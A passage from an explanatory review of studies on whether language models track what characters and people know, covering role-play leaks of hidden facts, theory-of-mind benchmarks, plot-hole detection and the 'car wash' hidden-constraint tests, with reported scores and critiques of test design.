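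They then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripted conversations and had it speak for one character at a time, without access to the other's secrets. The share of bargaining sessions that ended in a deal rose from 30 to 93 per cent, almost exactly the rate in the scripted conversations. In the mutual-friend task, the model barely improved. In one example, a character opened by asking about a specific friend, as a scripted character would, but it couldn't see the other character's list and picked the wrong name.

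The experiment shows that dialogue written with full knowledge of the situation can teach a model habits that make no sense for a speaker with limited knowledge, which partly supports Zhang's explanation. But the scripts came from another run of a language model, not from published fiction, and the trained model couldn't reveal facts it had never seen. So the experiment doesn't show that novels caused the errors in Zhang's scenes.

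*Resonant Minds* (2026) describes a system for animated conversational characters that gives each character its own model, because scripts can leak information between characters. With separate models, however, each model has to infer what the other character wants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of models negotiate with hidden preferences and then questioned them about each other. A model correctly identified what its partner believed about it 72.5 per cent of the time, but the partner's belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. Both had the same transcript, so a model could work out what impression it had made even when that impression was wrong.

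### Withholding the fact

Zhang tested several ways to stop characters repeating what they shouldn't know. The simplest was to have the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from the list. In the first experiment, this cut net use of forbidden information by 65 per cent and barely affected what characters said about permitted speech. But the method depends on the model writing a correct list. Gemma-4-31B and three other models wrote correct lists, and their characters then repeated almost nothing they shouldn't know. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91 per cent of its lists for foreign speech.

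Asking the model to filter the scene before answering caused the opposite problem, in which characters lacked knowledge they should have had. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, and then never reported the remark. Without the filter, it had reported such remarks 86 per cent of the time.

The most reliable method kept the fact out of the model's input. In what Zhang calls the character view, software uses the record to remove what the character couldn't perceive and leaves the rest. If Alex hides a glove where Mira can't see it, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away. Across all 11 models and four kinds of hidden event, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported permitted facts as often as before.

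Net use of zero is almost guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a randomly chosen fact it never received, and the measure cancels out any guesses. The more useful finding is that the character keeps everything it is entitled to know. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks in the four models Zhang tested, but characters then mentioned the visible part of the event only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent under the character view.

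The method could be adapted to prose fiction. Before writing Mara's line, a program could give the model only what she has seen, which is that a man on the platform has picked up her glove. The name "Theo" would not be there to copy. The same filtering would remove the entry about Buzz Lightyear that Ma and colleagues' ledger gave the narrator. But a person or program must first determine what each character knows. In Zhang's scenes this information is part of the design, whereas a novel rarely states it.

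In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to tag facts from eight novels with the characters who could know them. When the model plays a character, the system retrieves only the facts tagged for that character. For example, if Sherlock Holmes makes a deduction while Inspector Lestrade is absent, a model playing Lestrade shouldn't be able to confirm it. They tested the system on 4,386 multiple-choice questions, some of which the character should answer and some of which it should decline. With ordinary retrieval, GPT-5 mini correctly declined 10 per cent of the time, because the search retrieved the fact that the character lacked. With the full system, it correctly declined 81 per cent of the time.

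Other parts of the system also contributed, but when Tang and colleagues kept the same facts and ignored the tags, correct refusals fell to 50 per cent. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is, because the same judgements about who could know what also determine the test's right answers. Even with the tags and this advantage, the model failed to decline nearly a fifth of the time. It may have been guessing, or it may have remembered facts from the books that it learned in training, even though they had been removed from the prompt.

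### Characters from another time

The problem is most obvious when a model plays someone from the past, or a fictional character partway through a famous story. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed models playing characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, each at a particular moment in the story. A first-year Harry Potter shouldn't know whom he will marry. Hermione, at Christmas that year, shouldn't claim to have seen him receive the Invisibility Cloak, because she wasn't there.

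The full test has 10,895 questions, and the main results come from a sample of 600. The prompt told models not to reveal the future, but GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to only 46 per cent of the questions about future events. It scored 74 per cent when the character had missed a past event and 90 per cent when the character had been present.

Limiting retrieval to earlier parts of the story raised GPT-4o's score on future events to only 51 per cent. In a separate step, the model first worked out where in the books the event occurred and whether the character was there. If the event lay in the future, the program added a note to the prompt saying so. This raised the score to 94.5 per cent, or 95.5 with limited retrieval as well. However, accuracy on events the character had witnessed fell from 90 to 83 per cent, or 86 with limited retrieval, because the model sometimes misjudged the scene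 in the extra step. GPT-4o could often work out what the character shouldn't know, but didn't do so reliably when it simply answered in character.

Newer models still have the problem. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested models with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked whether a character knew of something from outside their time or fictional world, then asked a factual question about it, with "I cannot answer that question" or similar as one of five options. GPT-5.5 gave the right response to 87 per cent of the first kind of question and 45 per cent of the second. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94 and 64 per cent. Both did considerably better than the older GPT-4o, which scored only 19 per cent on the second kind.

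The test's design may explain part of the gap. The right answer to the first kind of question is always "No", so a model inclined to say "No" would do well without recognising anything. The test also has no factual questions that the character should answer, so it can't detect models that refuse too much, as Zhang's controls do. It is clearer that the models knew the facts they gave away. GPT-5.5 sometimes denied knowing a person or character but then chose the correct fact about them. In those cases, it also answered a check question correctly 98 per cent of the time when playing that person or character. Models broke the limits more often when playing American, British and Spanish characters than Korean or Indonesian ones. Han and colleagues suggest that models are worse at holding back when they know more about the character.

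Errors are harder to define when the character is dead. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures and asked them about US presidents. Llama 3.1 declined only 19 per cent of questions about presidents after the character's death, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 10 per cent. The prompt told them to output only the answer, which discourages refusal, and some users might want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics. But some answers contradicted themselves. Asked about the 46th president, a model playing Marie Curie said she didn't know, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden," although Pierre Curie died in 1906.

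Bai and colleagues also found a possible internal cause. A probe trained on Llama's activations distinguished dead people from living ones almost perfectly when the model was asked about them, but only about 85 per cent of the time when the model was playing them. In this case, playing a role may weaken the information the model can use about the character's situation. Zhang's models could usually state the limit correctly, so the two errors may have different causes.

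Knowledge from the future can also show up in style and attitudes. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that giving a modern model examples of period prose didn't make its writing fit the period. The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on old texts. This is the equivalent of Zhang's character view for knowledge acquired in training. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues tested such models on 866 questions set between 1831 and 1930. When a question called for a short passage in a given period voice, a model called Talkie 1930 ranked an authentic answer above the alternatives 25 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a version trained on web text and 9 per cent for a much larger modern model.

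When the models had to write their own answers, however, commercial models beat those trained only on historical texts, and none was fully convincing. A model that has never read about the future can't reveal it, but it has also learned to write from far less text. This remedy wouldn't help Mara either, because Theo's name comes from the scene itself.

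## Can models work out who knows what when they are tested on it?

When Zhang asked directly, most of the models could say what a character had heard. That skill is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and therefore what they will do. Psychologists have tested children for it since the 1980s, and researchers now give similar tests to language models. Recent models pass the classic tests almost perfectly. They do much worse when a question doesn't mention what someone knows but the answer depends on it. A model writing Mara's line faces a similar task, because nobody asks it what she knows.

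### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the standard test in 1983. In its best-known form, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who says "the box" has assumed that Sally knows what the child knows. Another version uses a misleading container, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. In both versions the other person's belief is false, so a child can't pass by reporting the facts.

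Michal Kosinski gave tests of this kind to language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote forty new items, to keep models from relying on memorised answers, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. The older GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, and a 100 per cent probability that she sees popcorn once she opens it.

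Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options, arguing that a test can work well for people and still mislead us about a machine, because the machine may reach the same answers in another way.

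Passing these tests may not depend on any ability specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief items partly with general machinery for detecting that a representation no longer matches the world. An out-of-date photograph is another example of such a mismatch.

### Small changes to the story

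To find out what GPT-3.5 was relying on, Ullman made eight small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that she believes it holds chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam can't read, and 87 per cent when she has filled the bag and written the label herself.

The other four alterations use a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When the containers were a glass chest and a clear plastic box, GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would think the cat was where he had left it. When asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, it gave the basket a 99 per cent probability. This last failure is the most damaging because it doesn't involve glass or labels. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

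Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, we conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply, not that it has 99 per cent learned. The argument is sound if the altered story tests the same ability as the original, but a story about a transparent bag also tests whether the model works out that a person can see what is inside.

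Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate the two by changing the transparent-container story a phrase at a time. GPT-4 got the original right 20 per cent of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40 per cent. When the story also said that she recognises what is inside, the score rose to 90 per cent. When it said instead that she recognises what the label says, the score was only 27 per cent. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. However, saying that she recognises what is inside comes close to stating what she knows, which the model is supposed to work out for itself.

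Newer models cope with most of the alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories based on seven of them, in case the originals were in the models' training data. With reasoning switched on, a Claude model got full marks on five of the seven, compared with 70 per cent of the marks without it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini also did well on these five. On ordinary Sally-Anne stories, the only error came from Grok 3 mini, on a question about what one character believes another believes.

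All the models did badly on the other two items. In one, a boy leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it while he is at school. He should see it as soon as he comes back, but every model failed. Claude, in its reasoning, called the story "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the problem is hard for a system that can't picture the scene. The question may also be ambiguous, since "where will he look?" could mean where he expects the flower to be before he sees the room. The study doesn't report human scores for these items, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the questions are at fault.

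Models' tendency to expect a false belief shows up more clearly in another set of scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, from a reworded collection of Sally-Anne stories. In some of these stories, the character has a true belief about where the object is. OpenAI's o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones, whereas GPT-4o got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief ones. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its false-belief score from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent but cut its true-belief score from 65.5 to 28.5, so its average stayed at 64. The extra reasoning changed which answer o3-mini favoured without making it any better at telling the two kinds of story apart. Not every model showed this pattern, as o1's true-belief score rose with more effort, but a high false-belief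 score is hard to interpret without the true-belief score.

FANToM, a test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, replaces these stories with conversations. Someone leaves a group chat and comes back, and the model answers questions about what that person knows of the part they missed. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. Even a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would answer ten independent questions correctly in only 35 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 11 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 38 and o1-preview 44. Yang and colleagues report 76 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4, but guessing earns 50 per cent on their scale, so the figures aren't comparable.

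### From knowledge to action

Most of these tests ask outright what someone thinks or knows. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, also asked what the person would do. Their benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

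- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid for them, was that reasonable?

Language models wrote the stories, which are based on ten types of everyday situation, such as second-hand sales and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only the stories that three human annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", which could give a model clues to the answer. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

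| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |

GPT-5 almost always said that people like Mary don't know about the problem, but then wrongly predicted what they would do more than a third of the time. Guessing would score about 50, and several models scored far below that in the last column because they consistently judged people by facts that those people didn't have.

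In one test item, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked what happens next, GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control rather than offer to help. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, reasoning that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and so the neighbour's main concern would be safety.

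Reminding models of their own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting actions rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and its score on judging them rose from 25 to 84. GPT-4o's score on predicting actions rose from 50 to 83, but it still got most of the judgements wrong. The models could evidently use the information once they were reminded of it.

The near-perfect scores in the first column call for some caution because the right answer to the first question is always "no", as in *CHARM*. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92 per cent on it, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62, most likely because the smaller model tends to say "no". The third question is also slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea for someone who knows all the facts. Neither problem affects the question about what Mary will do, which remains the best evidence of the gap.

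### The man in the brush

Yang and colleagues tested the same step from knowledge to action with more natural stories. Their first example of implausible knowledge is a character who knows a stranger's name at first glance, which is the same error as Mara's.

In the example story for the next-action test, Mark is in a park with his dog, Rufus, and throws a stick into the trees. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911. Mark doesn't know that anyone is hurt, so he will look for his dog.

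The test has 500 such questions. Yang and colleagues shortened stories from two fiction websites and had GPT-5 find or add a fact that a character couldn't know but would act on if they did. Human annotators then revised about 40 per cent of the material. For a second test, on detecting errors, GPT-5 rewrote one event in each story so that a character's words or actions relied on a fact they couldn't know. Models read 500 faulty stories and 500 sound ones, averaging about 600 words, and said whether each contained a logical error. Guessing scores 50 per cent overall on both tests.

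| | Next action | Sound stories accepted | Faulty stories caught | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 88 | 48 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 28 | 86 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 93 | 27 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 92 | 10 | 51 |

The detection scores combine two opposite faults. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, while Gemini 3 Pro reported errors in most of the stories that had none. In one of these error-free stories, a man doesn't see or speak to a former girlfriend again after he marries, and thirty years later she telephones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both called this a contradiction.

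One of the faulty stories resembles the platform scene. A woman called Jen, who wants a child, has private rules about never looking at children or talking about them. A stranger in a museum then recites the rules to her. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 caught the error, but GPT-5 explained away the stranger's words as a general remark about culture or a guess based on Jen's manner. Readers often supply such explanations to make sense of a story, so a model that has learned to read charitably will tend to miss these errors.

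More reasoning barely helped GPT-5, which scored 57 per cent on the next-action test with low effort and 58 with high. Having models write their own answer instead of choosing between two also made little difference, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. By contrast, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which sensitivity to what a character would know increased with size. The two findings are compatible if larger models pick up more of what characters know but don't use it when choosing an action.

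The human scores come from only two undergraduates, who answered 50 questions per task. If the 92 per cent rests on 50 answers, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 81 to 97 per cent, which is still clearly above the best model. For detection, the range is about 63 to 86 per cent, which includes Claude Opus 4.5's 68, so the study doesn't establish that people are better at detection.

The items are also deliberately hard for models, and Yang and colleagues call them "highly adversarial". They built each wrong option around the most striking fact in the story, and their annotators removed phrases that gave away what the character didn't know. Some items are questionable. In one, a first-person narrator stands in an alien control room full of symbols "I can't read", next to a green button. The narrator says the symbols on the button mean "Double-press Recall". Officers burst in, and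 all six models whose answers the paper prints had the narrator press the button to escape. The official answer is to ask the officers for help because the narrator can't read the label, even though the narrator has already said what it means.

### A missing ability or an unused one?

Yang and colleagues also ran both tests with an added instruction to focus on what the characters know. Average accuracy rose by 14.8 points on the next-action test and 12.6 on detection. The best next-action score reached 85 per cent, which cut the gap between the best model and people from 23 points to 7.

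Models seem able to understand how people's actions depend on what they know, but often fail to use that ability. This fits the gains from the instruction better than the conclusion that models lack the ability. The instruction contains no information about who knows what in any story, so it would do little to help a model that couldn't work this out.

Such a model could gain on the next-action test by taking a shortcut. The right option is always the one in which the character lacks the striking fact, so the instruction might prompt a model to pick whichever option ignores that fact. The test has no matching stories in which Mark follows Rufus and sees the injured person, which would expose the shortcut. The gain in detection is harder to explain this way. The overall detection score rose even though half of those stories are sound, and a model that became more suspicious of every story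 would lose points on the sound ones while gaining them on the faulty ones.

Models seem to lack some of this ability. In a further experiment on the faulty stories, Yang and colleagues highlighted both the event containing the error and the passage that introduced the fact, which removed the need to search for them. They scored how far the words a model marked as wrong overlapped with the passage it should have marked, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 without the highlighting, 0.30 with it, and 0.61 when they also pointed it to the type of error by telling it to consider what characters know. People scored 0.86 with the highlighting alone.

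Other studies also find that models do better when something draws attention to what a character doesn't know. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) inserted phrases such as "Liam does not know that" before events a character had missed. This raised scores on false-belief questions substantially without lowering scores on true-belief questions. They then had models write out what a character did and didn't know themselves. GPT-3.5's score on FANToM's false-belief questions rose from 11 to 58 per cent, although a general instruction to think step by step was enough to raise it to 49. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, which is now old.

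The reminders in SimpleToM and Zhang's role-play results both suggest that how well a model tracks what a fictional character knows depends partly on whether the prompt, or the model's own reasoning, raises the question before the character speaks.

### Finding plot holes

Implausible knowledge is one kind of plot hole. *Finding Flawed Fictions* tests models on continuity errors more generally, and defines one as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false. This definition alone would miss Mara's line, but the paper widens it to take into account what readers believe about the world, such as that strangers don't usually know each other's names.

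To insert a plot hole, the method splits a story into three acts and picks a fact from the first. A model rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. The method then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third, so that the later events contradict the first act. Other steps remove failed attempts, and at least three people check each remaining story. The final test has 207 faulty stories and 207 originals. They are mostly old fairy tales, myths and legends, and average 731 words.

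Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, correctly classified 76 per cent of the stories, the same as nine English students who judged a sample of 50. It was also about as good as the students at identifying the contradictory sentences. GPT-4o scored 64 per cent, and several open-weight models did little better than guessing. When the students made mistakes, it was mostly because they overlooked details, while models reported errors that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff or a magical event as a contradiction.

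On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model, o1, fell to 61 per cent. More reasoning rarely helped. On the short stories, o1 scored 71 per cent with low reasoning effort and 69 per cent with high effort. On the long ones, o3-mini with high effort almost never identified the right sentences. One reason may be that the number of sentence pairs to compare grows with the square of the story's length, and models often kept pursuing one mistaken hypothesis.

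These models date from early 2025 or before, and their results on long stories are out of date, at least for conspicuous errors. As described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found every explicit contradiction that Wan and Chen planted in far longer stories. It is less clear whether it would do as well on plot holes that a reader has to infer.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* then used its best detector to look for plot holes that models introduce themselves. The detector reported errors in 31 per cent of the original fairy tales and in at least 45 per cent of the summaries that models wrote of them. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while supposedly asleep. Wan and Chen's running summaries lost facts in a similar way.

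When models retold fairy tales in a modern setting, the rate of errors reported by a detector rose from 14 per cent in the originals to between 27 and 53 per cent, depending on the model. Some of these errors come from the change of setting. For example, a horse that talks to its owner is normal in a fairy tale, but in a modern city someone should be surprised. The errors reported in the originals are probably mostly false alarms, so the absolute rates are unreliable. The increases are more informative, though a detector that already misreads fantasy may be especially likely to flag magic in a modern setting.

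### Tests with a second player

Two studies from the summer of 2026 replace stories with games, in which a model has to act on what another player knows or intends. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model, each with a profession, try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". If both know both professions, "herb" is the natural choice. If the chef knows about the gardener but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, "time" is the safest choice.

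Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, almost all models failed unless prompted to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. A common mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared, which is also the mistake in Mara's line.

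The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest is weak evidence about other leading models, since the rest were a lightweight Gemini and open-weight models of at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have made its own choices easier to match to the expected ones.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which players do well by predicting an opponent. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people, adapting to opponents that reasoned at different depths.

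When GPT-4.1 was asked to predict its opponent's move before each choice, its average payoff in the first game rose from 18.5 to 27.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A higher payoff in this game therefore doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better, although GPT-4.1's gain looks like another case of an ability that needs a prompt. Both games also give the player a record of past moves to learn from, whereas the story about Mark doesn't show how he behaves when he doesn't know something.

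Nobody appears to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on SimpleToM or on Yang and colleagues' tests. The nearest evidence is Zhang's October study, in which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely let a character repeat a hidden fact. Those models may well do better on the next-action test than Claude Opus 4.5 did. However, Zhang's prompts recorded who could hear whom, while a model reading about Mark has to infer that he can't see into the brush.

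## Why does a familiar pattern outweigh a condition in the prompt?

Models can go wrong even when the text states the relevant fact. In an example from 2022, a narrator insists that a friend called Sally is a man, then spills milk and tells Sally about it. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, continued with "she said", giving "she" a probability of about 100 per cent. In a second story, Sally has no arms. The narrator runs past John, Sarah and Billy, who each wave hello. GPT-3 then had Sally wave too.

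Both errors follow a pattern instead of a fact stated about Sally, but the patterns come from different places. Most people called Sally are women, so "she" is usually right. The waving comes from the passage itself, where three friends in a row have just waved. GPT-3 gave "waved" a probability of only 35 per cent, so sampling again would probably have produced a different word, whereas "she" would have come up nearly every time.

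GPT-3 is long obsolete, and two hand-picked examples don't show how often the error occurs. Researchers have since measured the same conflict in newer models, often with a question whose most important condition is too obvious to state.

### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted four chatbots' answers to a question. He had told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The short distance is a cue for walking, but he needs to bring the car, which is a hidden constraint because the question doesn't state it. The post spread quickly, and according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

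Four days later, the AI company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. Eleven models chose "drive", the correct answer, on the first run. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten.

Some wrong answers put the car in the wrong place. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was still at home. Bad reasoning also led to some right answers. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right all ten times, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. The smaller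 model may understand errands better, or it may just favour driving.

People sometimes get this question wrong too. Of 10,000 people who answered it online, 71.5 per cent correctly chose "drive". Many probably answered quickly, but people also make mistakes when they take their time. On the candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test meant to be easy for humans, they were right 80 per cent of the time. The wording may mislead both people and models, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive can usually do either.

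Later models do better but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in one run of Opper's *I want to wash my car* poll but recommended walking in another. GPT-5.5 answered "walk" in the first of these runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both settled on driving in Opper's *i want to wash my car* discussion, but the models could read each other's answers. The question was also famous by then, so a newer model might have learned the answer from the internet.

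### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the hidden constraint combine. They used seven open-weight models, which let researchers read off the probability of each possible next word. After the question, they added the word "Final:" and compared how likely the model was to continue with WALK or DRIVE:

s = log P(WALK) − log P(DRIVE)

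A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, and a negative score means the reverse. A score of 2.2, for instance, means walking is about nine times as likely.

They asked the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. Plotting the scores against distance gives one curve for each errand.

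Li and colleagues found that in all seven models the car-wash curve fell with distance, much like the coffee curve. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. This is the pattern we would expect if the constraint were just one influence among others. If the constraint governed the decision, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero, because the car has to be at the car wash however short the trip.

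The table shows five of the models. The last two columns give the shortest tested distance at which the model preferred to drive.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
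| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by about 450 to 1, and to a car wash at the same distance by about 11 to 1. The purpose of the trip changed the odds considerably, but not enough to change the answer. The model favoured driving only at around a kilometre, a distance many people would drive anyway.

GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive to the car wash at every distance, so it would pass an ordinary test of whether it understood the question. Yet its preference for walking also fell as the distance grew. It got the right answer because that preference was weak to begin with, even for getting coffee 10 metres away.

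The same pattern appeared when the errand was filling the tank at a petrol station or replacing a flat tyre. In another test, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but five of the six models chose correctly at every price because the constraint had a larger effect. So a constraint that only shifts the curve can still produce the right answer if the shift is large enough.

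The result is clear, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that models don't reason about the constraint. Any two curves that fall with distance will be fairly well correlated. The shift also isn't quite constant, since for Qwen3-4B it was 13.9 at 10 metres but 10.1 on average. A model could also understand the constraint but be unsure what the question means. If the user might only want to visit the car wash, the distance should affect the answer.

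The scores also poorly predict what models do when they can write out a response. The method requires models to answer at once, without any reasoning. Tested this way, GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking 100 kilometres for a coffee. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash in all six phrasings of the question, but it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason.

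### Counting both kinds of error

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see how common the problem is beyond car washes. Its 500 prompts pair a cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. For example, an object may have to be at the destination, or a shop may not offer the service. On the 142 basic prompts in which the constraint applies, 14 models averaged 84 per cent.

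The models did much worse on prompts where an object had to be at the destination. They averaged 61.5 per cent on these prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 91 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both about 60, and Llama 4 Scout 29. Averages for the other kinds of prompt were between 82 and 93 per cent.

Li and colleagues wrote some scenarios with cues of several strengths, and weakening the cue raised accuracy in these from 70 to 84 per cent. This fits the idea that the cue competes with the constraint. But the weak version of the car-wash scenario puts the car wash about two miles away, where driving would be sensible even for someone who had forgotten that the car needs to be there.

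HOB's main scores share a weakness with the original question, which is that a model can do well on them by always choosing the cautious action, meaning the one that satisfies the constraint. Li and colleagues therefore recommend paired tests, and they define a model's selectivity as

S = P(cautious action when the constraint applies) − P(cautious action when it does not)

Suppose a model always answers "drive". That is correct when the question is about getting a car washed, so the first probability is 1 and the model gets full marks on an ordinary test. It gives the same answer when the question is about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, so the second probability is also 1 and its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answers "walk" also has a selectivity of 0. A model scores 1 only if it always answers "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card.

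HOB's own pairs aren't suitable for this measure because the two versions often differ in many words. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one, they changed "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. The results for five of the ten models, tested in July 2026, were:

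| | Cautious when the constraint applies | Cautious when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

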